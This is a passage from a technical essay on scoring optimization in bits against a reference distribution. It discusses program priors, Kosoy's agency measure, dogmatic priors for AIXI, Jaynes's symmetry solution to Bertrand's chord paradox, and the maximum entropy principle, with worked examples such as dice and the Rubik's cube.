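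Continuous spaces have a different problem, which is that scores have no upper limit. If side length is uniform, a cube whose side is within a thousandth of the maximum scores 9.97 bits, and one within a millionth scores 19.93. Halving the gap adds one bit. The exact best point has probability zero under every reference distribution that has a density, so hitting it scores infinitely many bits. In practice we measure to finite precision, which keeps the score finite but makes it depend partly on that precision.

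Infinite scores can also make averages hide differences in reliability. An optimizer that hits the exact best point once in a million tries, and gets the worst outcome otherwise, averages infinitely many bits, the same as one that hits it every time. Infinite scores can arise even with eight states, if we handle uncertainty by treating every lottery over the states as a separate outcome. A guarantee of X7 is then a single point in a continuum of lotteries. If we spread probability evenly over that continuum, the score for the guarantee rises from 3 bits to infinity, though the optimizer has done nothing different.

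### A prior over programs

The methods so far require someone to choose a variable or a rate of thinning out, and a bad choice could change the score by any number of bits. Another approach is to accept that some choice will remain but try to ensure that it changes scores by at most a constant. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post suggested doing this with a "Solomonoff prior", named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s as a general method of prediction.

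The idea is to pick outcomes by running random programs. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L). The lecture notes *Universal Learning* define the probability of a string x as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make the machine's output begin with x.

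The sum counts only the part of a program that the machine has read by the time x is complete, so programs that differ only after that point aren't counted separately. Short programs contribute most of the sum, and M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Strictly, M is a "semimeasure" rather than a probability distribution. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string.

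Suppose we have to choose between two universal machines, U and V. Some program of length k (a compiler, roughly) makes U behave like V, and putting those k bits in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U. U therefore gives every set of outputs at least 2^(−k) times the probability that V gives it. The same holds the other way round, with a compiler of length k′. This is the bounded ratio from the start of the section, so switching from V to U can raise a score by at most k bits and lower it by at most k′. This invariance theorem is usually stated for Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a constant when we change the machine. Unlike the 0.65 bits between random distances and random endpoints, the constant doesn't grow when we score a hundred results together, because one compiler is enough for all of them.

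The universal prior can also score a result far lower than a simple computable reference distribution does, but never much higher. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write such a prior as a weighted mixture of a very broad class of hypotheses, including all the computable ones. Every hypothesis gets some positive weight, for instance 2^(−L) if its description is L bits long. If a computable distribution takes 50 bits to describe, its weight is about 2^(−50), so no result can score more than about 50 bits higher under the mixture than under that distribution.

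We can't calculate the score exactly. As we run more programs, we find more that reach the target, so our estimate of the probability goes up and that of the score comes down. But there may always be a short program that reaches the target and that we haven't recognized yet.

### Ten million identical bits

In a comment, the philosopher Toby Ord compared a repetitive string with a song. The repetitive string scores 9,999,999 bits when we count strings, but very few under a program prior. If a program that prints zeros forever takes 20 bits on our machine, and so does one that prints ones, the probability of success is at least 2 × 2^(−20), so the score is at most 19 bits.

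The song's score is harder to predict. It can't be much higher than its score by counting, because the uniform distribution is easy to describe. The song would rank as harder than the repetitive string, as most people expect, if no very short program composes nice-sounding songs.

In his reply to Ord, Yudkowsky kept the count of strings and attributed the apparent easiness to the short program, which comes very early in the list of possible programs. He thinks impressiveness is a more complicated notion, which we should build from optimization rather than use to replace it.

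This is a consistent position, but it uses two reference distributions, one over strings for the optimization and another over programs for the impressiveness. They also treat repetition differently. Yudkowsky points out that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to write it only once, while Deep Blue has to optimize each game separately. Suppose a machine leaves the eight-state puzzle in its best state a thousand times. By counting, it scores 3,000 bits. Under a program prior, the score barely rises after the first few runs, because a program like "print 7 for ever" outputs the whole record. The scores of independent achievements therefore don't add under a program prior. This makes it worse for measuring how much a system has accomplished, but probably better for measuring how hard the system was to build.

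### Comparing a policy with other programs

Vanessa Kosoy has used a program prior to score policies instead of outcomes. Her measure of "goal-directed intelligence" starts from a policy, a utility function, and the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. We find the shortest program for any policy that achieves at least as much expected utility as the given one under those beliefs. We then subtract from its length the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the beliefs, using a KL divergence between the beliefs and the universal prior as the number of bits for the beliefs. If the shortest program takes 500 bits, the utility function takes 60 and the beliefs take 40, the result is 400 bits. The policy's score is the highest result that any choice of utility function and beliefs gives it.

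Kosoy notes that this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure when the utility function and beliefs are held fixed, with policies in place of outcomes and 2^(−K) as the reference weights. The subtraction deals with orderings made up after the event. Any behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of a goal if the goal is to behave that way, but describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the score is near zero. Changing the universal machine changes the score only by a constant.

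Kosoy developed the idea further in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 research plan, under the name ADAM (Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure). She suggests reading it as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. Most of its properties were unknown at the time. For instance, it was only a conjecture that a randomly generated policy will usually score low. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which tries to describe agents as part of the physical world, includes the reference distribution explicitly in its definition of intelligence. The definition scores an agent relative to a "baseline policy mixture", for which the text suggests a simplicity prior without requiring one.

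To infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour, one variant in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* fixes the agent's beliefs as a universal prior. Changing the machine that measures description lengths still shifts the result by at most a constant, but this bound does not cover changes to the machine that defines the beliefs.

### When the constant is larger than the score

The constant in the invariance theorem can be large. Suppose someone has ten million bits of random noise and wants it to look easy to produce. They can build a universal machine that prints the noise if the first bit of its program is 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. The noise then has a probability of at least 1/2, so it scores at most 1 bit instead of roughly ten million. No other score rises by more than 1 bit. The theorem still holds, because a compiler from the rigged machine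 to the ordinary one has to contain the noise, which makes the constant roughly ten million bits.

Requiring short compilers in both directions would rule out this machine, but it wouldn't help with small scores. A result worth 3 bits, such as the best of eight states, means nothing if switching to an equally reasonable machine could change its score by 30 bits.

Leike and Hutter show how much harm the choice of reference distribution can do in a related setting, where the prior is over environments instead of outcomes. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. They also study the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward across all these environments using the same kind of prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the intelligence score does too.

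Their "dogmatic prior" gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An AIXI with this prior keeps to the policy unless its expected reward falls below a small threshold ε. It never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out. The prior is still universal, since every environment keeps some positive weight. Leike and Hutter can choose the prior to bring AIXI's intelligence score as close as they like to the minimum, and to bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the maximum.

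The machines behind these priors don't need enormous compilers to simulate each other. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 10 bits for a threshold of 0.001. The compiler for running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one includes a description of the favoured policy, which is short if the policy is "do nothing".

The ratio between the two priors is bounded here as well, but the bound gives no protection because Legg-Hutter intelligence is an average, not a logarithm. A factor of 1,000 moves a score in bits by about 10, which hardly matters if the score is in the millions, but it can move a score between 0 and 1 from nearly perfect to nearly worthless. Kosoy's measure does better because it is in bits and penalizes strange beliefs, though a low score on it is as uncertain as any other low score.

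*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and notes that adding exploration can ease the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This works because the agent keeps collecting evidence that corrects its prior. When we use a prior to score a result, however, we don't update it on later evidence, so any bias from the choice of machine stays in the score.

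It would help if one machine were clearly more natural than the others. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate each other. He gave each machine a probability of simulating another that depended on the length of the compiler, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter add that requiring short compilers relative to some standard machine only moves the question to the choice of that standard.

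## Can symmetry single out one distribution?

Picking a universal machine involves the same kind of guess as picking a variable. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that symmetry could replace the guess. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he accepted that Bertrand's paradox shows how bad intuition is at judging which events are equally likely. He proposed asking instead which problems are equivalent. If two people know the same things and face problems that look the same to them, they should assign the same probabilities.

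Bertrand didn't specify the size, position or orientation of his circle. Jaynes argued that if Bertrand's question has an answer, it can't depend on these things. Rotating, resizing or shifting the circle gives an equivalent problem. These transformations form a group, which means that undoing one, or carrying out one after another, is also a transformation of the same kind. Jaynes looked for the distribution that stays the same under all of them.

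In 1912, Henri Poincaré worked out which distribution over straight lines stays the same when we rotate or shift the plane. Later writers ignored the result. Jaynes thought this was because they saw no reason to expect random lines to have that property. He argued that the lines should have it because Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position.

### From three symmetries to one half

A long straw falls across a circle of radius R, and the part inside the circle forms a chord. The chord's midpoint lies at a distance r from the centre in a direction θ. We want f(r, θ), the probability per unit of area that the midpoint lies there.

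The first symmetry is rotation. Two observers who look at the circle from different sides measure θ from different starting lines, but they have the same problem, so they must use the same density. The density therefore can't depend on θ and must be a function f(r), a condition that all of Bertrand's constructions satisfy.

For scale, draw a smaller circle with the same centre and a radius of aR, where a is less than 1. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, so the distribution for the large circle already determines the one for the small circle. But somebody who sees only the small circle has the same problem as before, so the two distributions must have the same shape. Jaynes works with the density here, but the step is easier to follow if P(t) stands for the probability that the chord passes within t times the radius of the centre. Among the straws that cross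 the small circle, the fraction that pass within t times its radius is P(at)/P(a). This has to equal P(t), so

P(at) = P(a) · P(t).

Only power functions satisfy this equation for all a and t, so P(t) = t^q for some positive number q. The density is then f(r) = q·r^(q−2)/(2πR^q).

Choosing distances uniformly gives q = 1, and choosing midpoints uniformly gives q = 2. Choosing endpoints uniformly doesn't give a power, so it fails the test. With random endpoints on the large circle, a third of the chords are longer than the side of the triangle. On a circle half that size, 48% of the chords made by the same straws would be longer than the side of that circle's triangle. Random endpoints can therefore be right for at most one size of circle.

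Translation settles q. Take a second circle of the same size whose centre is a distance b away. A straw at a distance r from the first centre is at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the second. The observers of the two circles have the same problem, so they must use the same q. They must also give any bundle of straws that crosses both circles the same probability, because it is the same event. For a narrow bundle, that probability is proportional to r^(q−1). If q were 2, a bundle that passes 0.2R from one centre and 0.1R from the other would be twice as probable for the first observer as for the second. The two can agree about every bundle only if q = 1, which gives

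f(r) = 1/(2πRr).

The density of the chord's midpoint is proportional to 1/r, where r is its distance from the centre. A thin ring at that distance has circumference 2πr, so the factors of r cancel and every distance from 0 to R is equally likely. The chord therefore passes within R/2 of the centre with probability 1/2. These are the long chords, so Bertrand's device, which always draws long chords, scores 1 bit.

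Jaynes noted that translation invariance alone determines this answer. Scale invariance then serves as a check, because no distribution would have satisfied both requirements if they had conflicted.

### Straws and skill

Jaynes also tried it with Charles Tyler. They stood and tossed broom straws at a circle on the floor, five inches across, until 128 had crossed it. They sorted the chords into ten groups by length and compared the counts with the predicted distribution. The fit was so close that Jaynes called it embarrassing. With 128 chords, a probability of 1/2 for long ones is easy to tell from 1/3 or 1/4.

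Jaynes uses skill to explain why a distribution derived from what we don't know can predict anything. If straws don't follow his distribution, they must form different patterns of chords on different circles. Someone who can't even be sure of hitting the circle surely can't produce one pattern on it and another on a circle beside it. His distribution therefore takes the least skill to produce, though a very precise machine could produce any other.

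This idea is attractive for scoring optimization because a reference distribution is supposed to contain no optimization, and a process with no control over the details seems a good candidate. But Jaynes had no proof that symmetry always gives the distribution that takes the least skill. He had checked about a dozen problems without finding a counterexample. He hoped that someone might define a measure on all possible degrees of skill and show that nearly all of them, by that measure, lead to the symmetric answer, but the measure would be another reference distribution to choose.

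He had better evidence from physics. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. His prediction about how viscosity depends on density seemed to go against common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference outright has to explain successes like this one.

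### When every outcome can turn into every other

In a finite outcome space, if a transformation carries outcome x to outcome y and must leave the distribution unchanged, x and y must have equal probability. If the group of such transformations can carry any outcome to any other, all n outcomes have probability 1/n.

According to Jaynes, the odds at poker can't depend on the order of the cards before the shuffle, because nobody tells us what it was. All 52! orders of the pack are therefore equivalent. A machine that always delivers the pack in one particular order scores log₂ 52!, or about 226 bits. Jaynes doesn't claim that real shuffles must make the original order irrelevant. If the odds do depend on it, we say that someone hasn't shuffled properly.

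A smaller group of symmetries may not determine every probability. For the device that turns on two switches, if the only symmetry is exchanging the switches, then "left on, right off" is as likely as the reverse, but "both on" can have any probability from 0 to 1. If we can also exchange on and off for each switch, all four combinations must be equally likely, so turning both on scores 2 bits. That rules out the 1.58 bits we got by treating none, one and two as equally likely. But we can exchange on and off only if neither is easier to reach, which isn't true of the levers with four notches.

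Symmetry can also single out one distribution on a continuous space if the group is compact, which roughly means that its transformations don't run off to infinity. The rotations of a circle form a compact group, since they come back to where they started. If such a group can carry any outcome to any other, exactly one distribution stays the same under all its transformations. It comes from the Haar measure that Gyenis and Rédei use.

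On a continuous space, however, many different groups can each single out a distribution. For example, we can take cubes with sides between 0 and 1 and join the ends of that range to make a loop. Shifts along the loop carry any side length to any other, and only the uniform distribution over side lengths is unchanged by all of them. If we make a loop out of the volumes instead, only the uniform distribution over volumes is unchanged. We can construct such a group for any distribution that has a positive density everywhere in the range. We replace each outcome with the probability, under that distribution, of getting no more than it, shift that number around a loop, and convert back. Symmetry therefore selects a distribution only if we have a reason to prefer one group.

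### Solving a Rubik's cube

The face turns of a Rubik's cube generate a group that can carry any of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable positions to any other. Merino and Subercaseaux (2025), in *A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube*, prove that the moves don't distinguish any of these positions from the others. If you recolour a scrambled cube so that each face has a single colour, the moves work exactly as before, so they don't single out the old solved position. If the reference distribution has to respect this symmetry, every position is equally likely, and the solved one scores log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65.2 bits.

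The score still depends on the preference ordering. If we rank positions by how few turns they are from being solved, 19 positions are at least as good as a cube one turn away (the solved one and the 18 that a single turn can reach), so that cube scores 61.0 bits.

The symmetric distribution also describes a real process, since every position eventually becomes about equally likely if we keep making random turns. *Rubik's Cube Scrambling Requires at Least 26 Random Moves* (2024) puts a lower limit on how long this takes. By the usual convention, a cube is well scrambled once the probability of every event differs by at most 1/4 from its probability under the uniform distribution. This standard is good enough for many purposes but not for counting bits, because a distribution could meet it and still give the solved position a probability of almost 1/4. That would reduce the solved position's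 score from 65.2 bits to about 2. After only two random turns, a solved cube is solved again one time in 18, so the solved position would score only 4.2 bits.

We could also choose a larger group. If we allow people to take the cube apart and reassemble it at random, there are 12 times as many possible positions, because turning can solve only one in 12 of the reassembled cubes. This adds log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, and raises the solved cube's score to 68.8 bits. If we also allow people to peel off the stickers and put them back anywhere, leaving only the centres in place, there are about 2.9 × 10³³ patterns and the score is 111.2 bits. The solved cube is the same each time. The rules of the puzzle are a good reason to count only turns, but they no longer apply if we tell a robot to produce a solved cube by any means.

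### Weights that add up to infinity

Sizes, durations and rates often have no natural maximum. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, applied his method to several such quantities. In one example, two observers estimate how often a random event happens, using watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the right time scale, changing the unit of time shouldn't change the form of their distribution. The only weighting that satisfies this is proportional to 1/s, where s is the rate. It gives the range from 1 to 2 the same weight as the range from 10 to 20.

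This works well for the cube factory. Weighting the sides s by 1/s also weights the volumes v by 1/v, so it no longer matters which variable we start with. But the weight between a and b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as a approaches zero or b goes to infinity. The distribution is therefore improper, and we can't calculate bits from it until we choose a range.

Suppose the factory makes cubes with sides between 0.01 and 1. A side of at least 0.9 then has probability ln(1/0.9)/ln(100), or about 0.023, and scores 5.45 bits. Using volumes between 0.000001 and 1 gives the same score. But if the smallest possible side is 0.1, the score is 4.45 bits, and if it is 0.0001, the score is 6.45 bits. With no minimum, the score is infinite. The choice of variable no longer affects the score, but the size of the smallest cube does, even though nobody wants small cubes. Strictly speaking, a known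 maximum also breaks the symmetry, because it provides information about the scale.

A range with two ends doesn't always solve this problem. Jaynes also considered an unknown probability of success θ, between 0 and 1. He imagined a large population that has read conflicting reports about θ, and assumed that new evidence would shift everyone's opinion but leave the overall distribution of opinions unchanged. This condition leads to a weighting of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), whose total is infinite because it grows too quickly near 0 and 1. Jaynes thought a uniform distribution was right for someone who already knows that both success and failure are possible. So a small difference in what we claim not to know can determine whether we get a usable distribution.

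The straw example avoids this difficulty because we ignore straws that miss the circle. The weighting that rotations and shifts leave unchanged also has an infinite total over all the lines in the plane, but its total over the lines that cross one circle is finite.

### Who decides which symmetries a problem has?

Jaynes points out that Bertrand also failed to mention the brightness of Betelgeuse and the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay. He agrees that an answer mustn't depend on these facts, but adds that this doesn't help unless we already thought they might matter. In *Prior Probabilities*, he concludes that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a distribution, so we have to specify which operations turn the problem into an equivalent one.

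So the method replaces a choice of distribution with a choice of operations. This is still an improvement, because it is easier to discuss whether moving the circle changes the question than whether midpoints or distances should be uniform.

Shackel argued in 2007 that Jaynes had made this choice without noticing and so had solved a narrower problem than the one Bertrand set. In the translation step, Jaynes links a chord of one circle to the chord of another circle that lies on the same line. This makes sense for straws, because one straw can cross both circles. But Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, and choosing a chord in one circle doesn't choose a chord in any other.

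Jaynes could reply that Bertrand originally spoke of drawing a line at random across a circle, and that a line, unlike a chord, extends beyond the circle. He also considered his approach more useful than the usual view that the question is ill-posed, because it leads to predictions that we can test. He didn't claim that it was more correct.

Alon Drory's objection is harder to answer. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, he keeps Jaynes's requirements of rotation, scale and translation and derives Bertrand's other answers from them. In one version, we throw a dart with a straw attached, then turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we shift the circle, the dart stays where it is, so the midpoint is the same but the chord is different. With Jaynes's straws, the chord stayed on the same line but its midpoint changed. The requirement that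 shifting the circle makes no difference now gives q = 2, so the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

Drory uses a spinner to get 1/3. We stand at the centre of the circle, spin a needle, and walk in the direction it points until we reach the edge. There we spin it again and draw the chord in the new direction. Resizing the circle doesn't change the angles, and we have to know where the circle is before we start, so neither scale nor translation symmetry constrains the angles. But the problem doesn't specify which way we face at each spin, so both angles must be uniform. Random endpoints, which failed Jaynes's scale test, are now the only answer that the symmetries allow.

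To address the possible objection that darts and spinners choose points while straws choose chords directly, Drory tried a procedure that also uses a physical line. He balanced a thin stick upright at a random point on the edge of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the side of the triangle. That proportion, 0.339, is close to the 1/3 he had derived from symmetry. If the probability were 1/2, as it is for Jaynes's straws, we would expect about 181 long chords, and a result as low as 123 would be extremely unlikely.

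The two experiments gave different answers, and each confirms a calculation about only one procedure, so neither can show that its answer is right for random chords in general. Drory concludes that we must choose the procedure first, and that this choice determines what "the same under translation" means. He still finds the method useful once we have chosen. For example, straws don't pick midpoints directly, so it isn't obvious how to apply the principle of indifference to them, but the symmetries give the distribution at once. We must still decide which unskilled process to compare our chord-drawing device with, and that choice determines whether we measure 1, 1.58 or 2 bits.

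Sometimes a problem has too many symmetries for any one distribution to satisfy. Jaynes didn't see how to apply his method clearly to the mixture of wine and water. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could meet every requirement.

### Outcomes with little symmetry

Dice, cards and Rubik's cubes are unusual because people made them symmetrical on purpose. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that each face is equally likely. Most things we would like an optimizer to improve don't come with a guarantee that each outcome is equally likely.

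Merino and Subercaseaux give an example of a network that lacks the Rubik's cube's symmetry. It has nine points, all joined to each other, and a tail of three more points attached to one of the nine. Suppose the points are the states of a system and the links are the steps it can take. We can exchange the eight points that don't touch the tail without changing the network, so they must have equal probability. The other four points can't change places with any others. If an optimizer's goal is to reach the end of the tail, we can give it any score from zero bits upwards and still respect the symmetry.

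Chess has a symmetry too, since we can swap White and Black if we also reflect the board so that the players' ends change places. But this symmetry only sorts positions into pairs, and doesn't determine how likely one pair is compared with another.

Symmetry seems to work better for strings of bits. Flipping bits can turn any string into any other of the same length, so if flipping doesn't change a string's probability, all strings of that length are equally likely. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to count strings equally. A prior over programs lacks that symmetry, because flipping bits at random can turn a string that a short program produces into one that no short program produces. The symmetry is even less plausible for text, since anyone who knows a language knows that its letters aren't interchangeable.

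Learning more about a system usually removes symmetries. If we know only the number of states in the eight-state system, we can exchange any two of them without changing the problem, so each has a probability of 1/8 and X7 scores 3 bits. Once we learn that the system tends to run down, exchanging X0 and X7 does change the problem, and we can't use symmetry to decide whether X7 should have a probability of 1/128 or 1/1,000.

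## Does maximum entropy remove the choice?

Symmetry is little help once we know something that sets the outcomes apart, such as their average. For these cases, Jaynes (1957) proposed in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that we use the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that agree with what we know. He described it as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If we know only the list of outcomes, this is the uniform distribution, so the principle of indifference is a special case.

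### A die that averages 4.5

*The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) examines a simple illustration that Jaynes invented. A die has averaged 4.5 over many throws, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face, knowing nothing else about the die.

Many distributions fit. The die might land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, or on 6 seven times in ten and otherwise on 1. To find the one with the largest entropy, imagine taking a tiny probability 2ε away from face 2 and giving half of it to face 1 and half to face 3. The total and the average stay the same. The entropy −Σ p ln p changes by about

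ε(2 ln p₂ − ln p₁ − ln p₃).

At the maximum this must be zero, because otherwise a small shift in one direction or the other would increase the entropy. So p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, which means that each face is more probable than the one before it by a constant factor. More generally, if we know that some quantity f(x) has the average F, then

p(x) = e^(λf(x)) / Z,

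where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and we choose λ so that the average of f comes out as F. (Maximum entropy policies, which MEG uses, have a similar form.)

For the die, the constant factor is about 1.449, and the probabilities from 1 to 6 are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. If high numbers are better, a six scores 1.5 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for a fair die.

The lower score makes sense if we are scoring someone who throws a die that was already loaded. It makes less sense if we are scoring the person who loaded it, since the high average is part of what they achieved. If they loaded it perfectly, the average would be 6, the only distribution with that average would make a six certain, and they would score zero. So we have to decide which information belongs in the reference distribution before we can maximize entropy.

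### Why the largest entropy?

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes justifies maximum entropy using only counting. In nearly all sequences of 1,000 die throws that average 4.5, the faces appear about as often as the maximum entropy distribution predicts. A distribution whose probabilities rise in equal steps, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, also averages 4.5 and looks similar, but tens of millions of times as many sequences match the maximum entropy frequencies as match this one's.

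Jaynes didn't think this guarantees a correct prediction. The prediction is correct only if our information includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. Around 1900, for instance, physicists knew that a maximum entropy calculation gave the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels. The counting argument also assumes a uniform distribution over sequences, because it gives every sequence the same weight.

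Flemming Topsøe, and later Grünwald and Dawid in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004), developed a justification that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution r and incurs a loss of −log r(x), called log loss, when x happens. An opponent may choose any true distribution q under which f has average F. If the forecaster announces the exponential distribution p, the loss is ln Z − λf(x), so the expected loss is ln Z − λF whatever q the opponent chooses. For the die, this is 2.33 bits, the entropy of p. If the forecaster announces any other r, the opponent can choose p as the true distribution, and the expected loss then exceeds 2.33 bits by the KL divergence from r to p. So the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

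Log loss is the number of bits a result would score if no other outcome were as good. So with p as the reference, a die that averages 4.5 can't score more than 2.33 of these bits on average. This seems desirable in a reference distribution, because a process that only satisfies the constraint won't look surprising on average. But bits of optimization are usually based on the probability of all outcomes at least as good as the result, and the theorem doesn't cover that measure.

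In 1980, Shore and Johnson asked which methods of inference give consistent answers when there is more than one way to take the same information into account. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) lists their four axioms. The answer must be unique, and it mustn't depend on the coordinates. Information about a subset of the outcomes must have the same effect whether we treat that subset alone or as part of the whole. Information about independent systems must also have the same effect whether we treat them separately or together. Shore and Johnson concluded that we should minimize the KL divergence from a prior distribution, so someone who accepts all four axioms still needs a prior. If the prior is uniform, this amounts to maximizing entropy.

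In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1997) argues that these uniqueness proofs either are flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions. He finds that a larger family of measures, the Rényi entropies, satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. One of these is −log Σ p². If we maximize it for the die, we get the probabilities that rise in equal steps, so a six scores 1.69 bits instead of 1.53.

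Two dice show what the axiom about independent systems rules out. Suppose we know only that each die averages 4. If we maximize −log Σ p² for one die, a six has probability 0.238, so two sixes score 4.14 bits when we treat the dice separately. If we maximize it over the 36 joint results, two sixes have probability 0.052 and score 4.28 bits. The joint distribution contains a correlation that the constraints don't mention. With Shannon's entropy, the joint score is the sum of the separate scores. I think this favours Shannon's entropy for scoring, though having no information about a correlation doesn't establish that the dice are independent.

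Papers still disagree about which entropy to maximize. The 2018 paper rejects Rényi entropies because they bias the inference. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) replies, in effect, that strongly correlated systems often violate the independence assumption, and recommends a wider family of entropies for them. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds the axiom that a uniform distribution should give no information about which member of a family to use, and finds that only Rényi entropies remain.

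### Continuous outcomes bring back the problem

For a continuous quantity, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, whose value depends on the variable used. Changing units adds the same constant to the entropy of every distribution, so the same distribution still has the largest entropy. Squaring the variable adds an amount that differs between distributions, so a different one may now have the largest entropy. If we know only the range of the cubes' sides, maximizing entropy gives a uniform distribution over whichever variable we chose, and the factory's score is again 3.32, 2.40 or 1.88 bits.

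Jaynes recognized the problem and offered a repair in 1963, which he explains again in *Prior Probabilities*. He starts with a finite set of points and lets them become denser. The entropy that results, apart from a constant, is

H = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) describes how densely the points lie around x. This is the background measure. Like a KL divergence, H stays the same when we change the variable. The distribution with the largest entropy is now

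p(x) = m(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z.

This solves the problem of inconsistent answers, but we have to supply m. Suppose we know only that x is positive and averages 1, and an optimizer that prefers large values achieves at least 10. If the background is uniform in x, the density is e^(−x), and the probability of 10 or more is e^(−10). If it is uniform in x², then m(x) is proportional to x, because equal steps in x² correspond to ever smaller steps in x. The density becomes 4x·e^(−2x), which also averages 1, and the probability of 10 or more is 21e^(−20).

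| Background uniform in | Density, up to a constant | Probability of at least 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | e^(−x/2)/√x | 0.0016 | 9.3 bits |
| x | e^(−x) | 0.000045 | 14.4 bits |
| x² | x·e^(−2x) | 0.000000043 | 24.5 bits |

The information is the same in every row, so the difference between 14.4 and 24.5 bits comes entirely from the background measure. On its own, the information implies only that the score is at least 3.32 bits, because a positive quantity that averages 1 can reach 10 at most one time in ten. It sets no upper limit on the score.

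Jaynes acknowledged that if we know only the range, the maximum entropy distribution is just m, scaled to add up to 1. So m already has to represent complete ignorance, and he called the difficulty of finding such a distribution "ancient". His transformation groups were meant to find it. For a quantity whose scale we don't know, they give m = 1/x. In this example, that leaves us with e^(−λx)/x, whose total is infinite because of the values near zero, so no distribution has the largest entropy. If we also require x to be at least 0.01, we get a usable distribution and a score of 6.3 bits, but the score depends on the minimum we chose.

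### Lists, averages and updating

Jaynes was more confident about discrete outcomes, and wrote in 1968 that maximum entropy might prove to be the final solution there. Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the maximum entropy distribution can still depend on how we divide up the possibilities, even if every division is compatible with the same information.

For example, suppose we know that the device with two switches has an average of 1.2 switches on. If we maximize entropy over the four combinations, each switch is on with probability 0.6, independently of the other, so turning on both scores 1.47 bits. If we instead maximize entropy over the number of switches on, two has probability 0.438, so turning on both scores 1.19 bits. Jaynes could reply that the four combinations are the real possibilities and the counts only summarize them. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about switches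 that we don't get from maximizing entropy.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a different objection in 1971. Before we know anything about the die, maximum entropy gives a three or a four a combined probability of 1/3. This falls to 0.28 if we learn that the expected value is 4.5, and it falls for every other expected value except 3.5. But by the ordinary rules of probability, our current probability must equal the average of the probabilities we would assign after learning the expected value, weighted by how likely we are to learn each value. The average can be 1/3 only if we are already certain that the expected value is 3.5, which is strange when we know nothing about the die.

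Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the result shows consistency with Bayes' rule, not inconsistency. They are right that the uniform distribution has an expected value of 3.5, but this doesn't mean we should be certain that the die's long-run average will be 3.5. Shimony, in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, made the same objection to another defender, Hobson, and extended it.

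One reply is that we learn the results of throws and update on those, rather than on an expected value. But then we need a rule for turning the results into a constraint, and Uffink (1996) argues that Jaynes didn't adequately justify the usual rule, which sets the expected value equal to the observed average. That rule looks reasonable after a million throws, but after a single throw that lands on six, it gives an expected value of 6, so a second six scores zero bits. Uffink shows that other rules lead to very different distributions, and that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating depends crucially on the rule.

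These objections are less damaging if we only want a fixed standard for comparing results, since we don't have to believe or update a standard. They matter more if we want to treat a high score as evidence of an optimizer.

### Maximum entropy and Bertrand's chords

Jaynes's 1973 paper on Bertrand's paradox mentions maximum entropy in its abstract, but its solution doesn't use it. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, tried to apply the principle and concluded that it can't give a unique answer.

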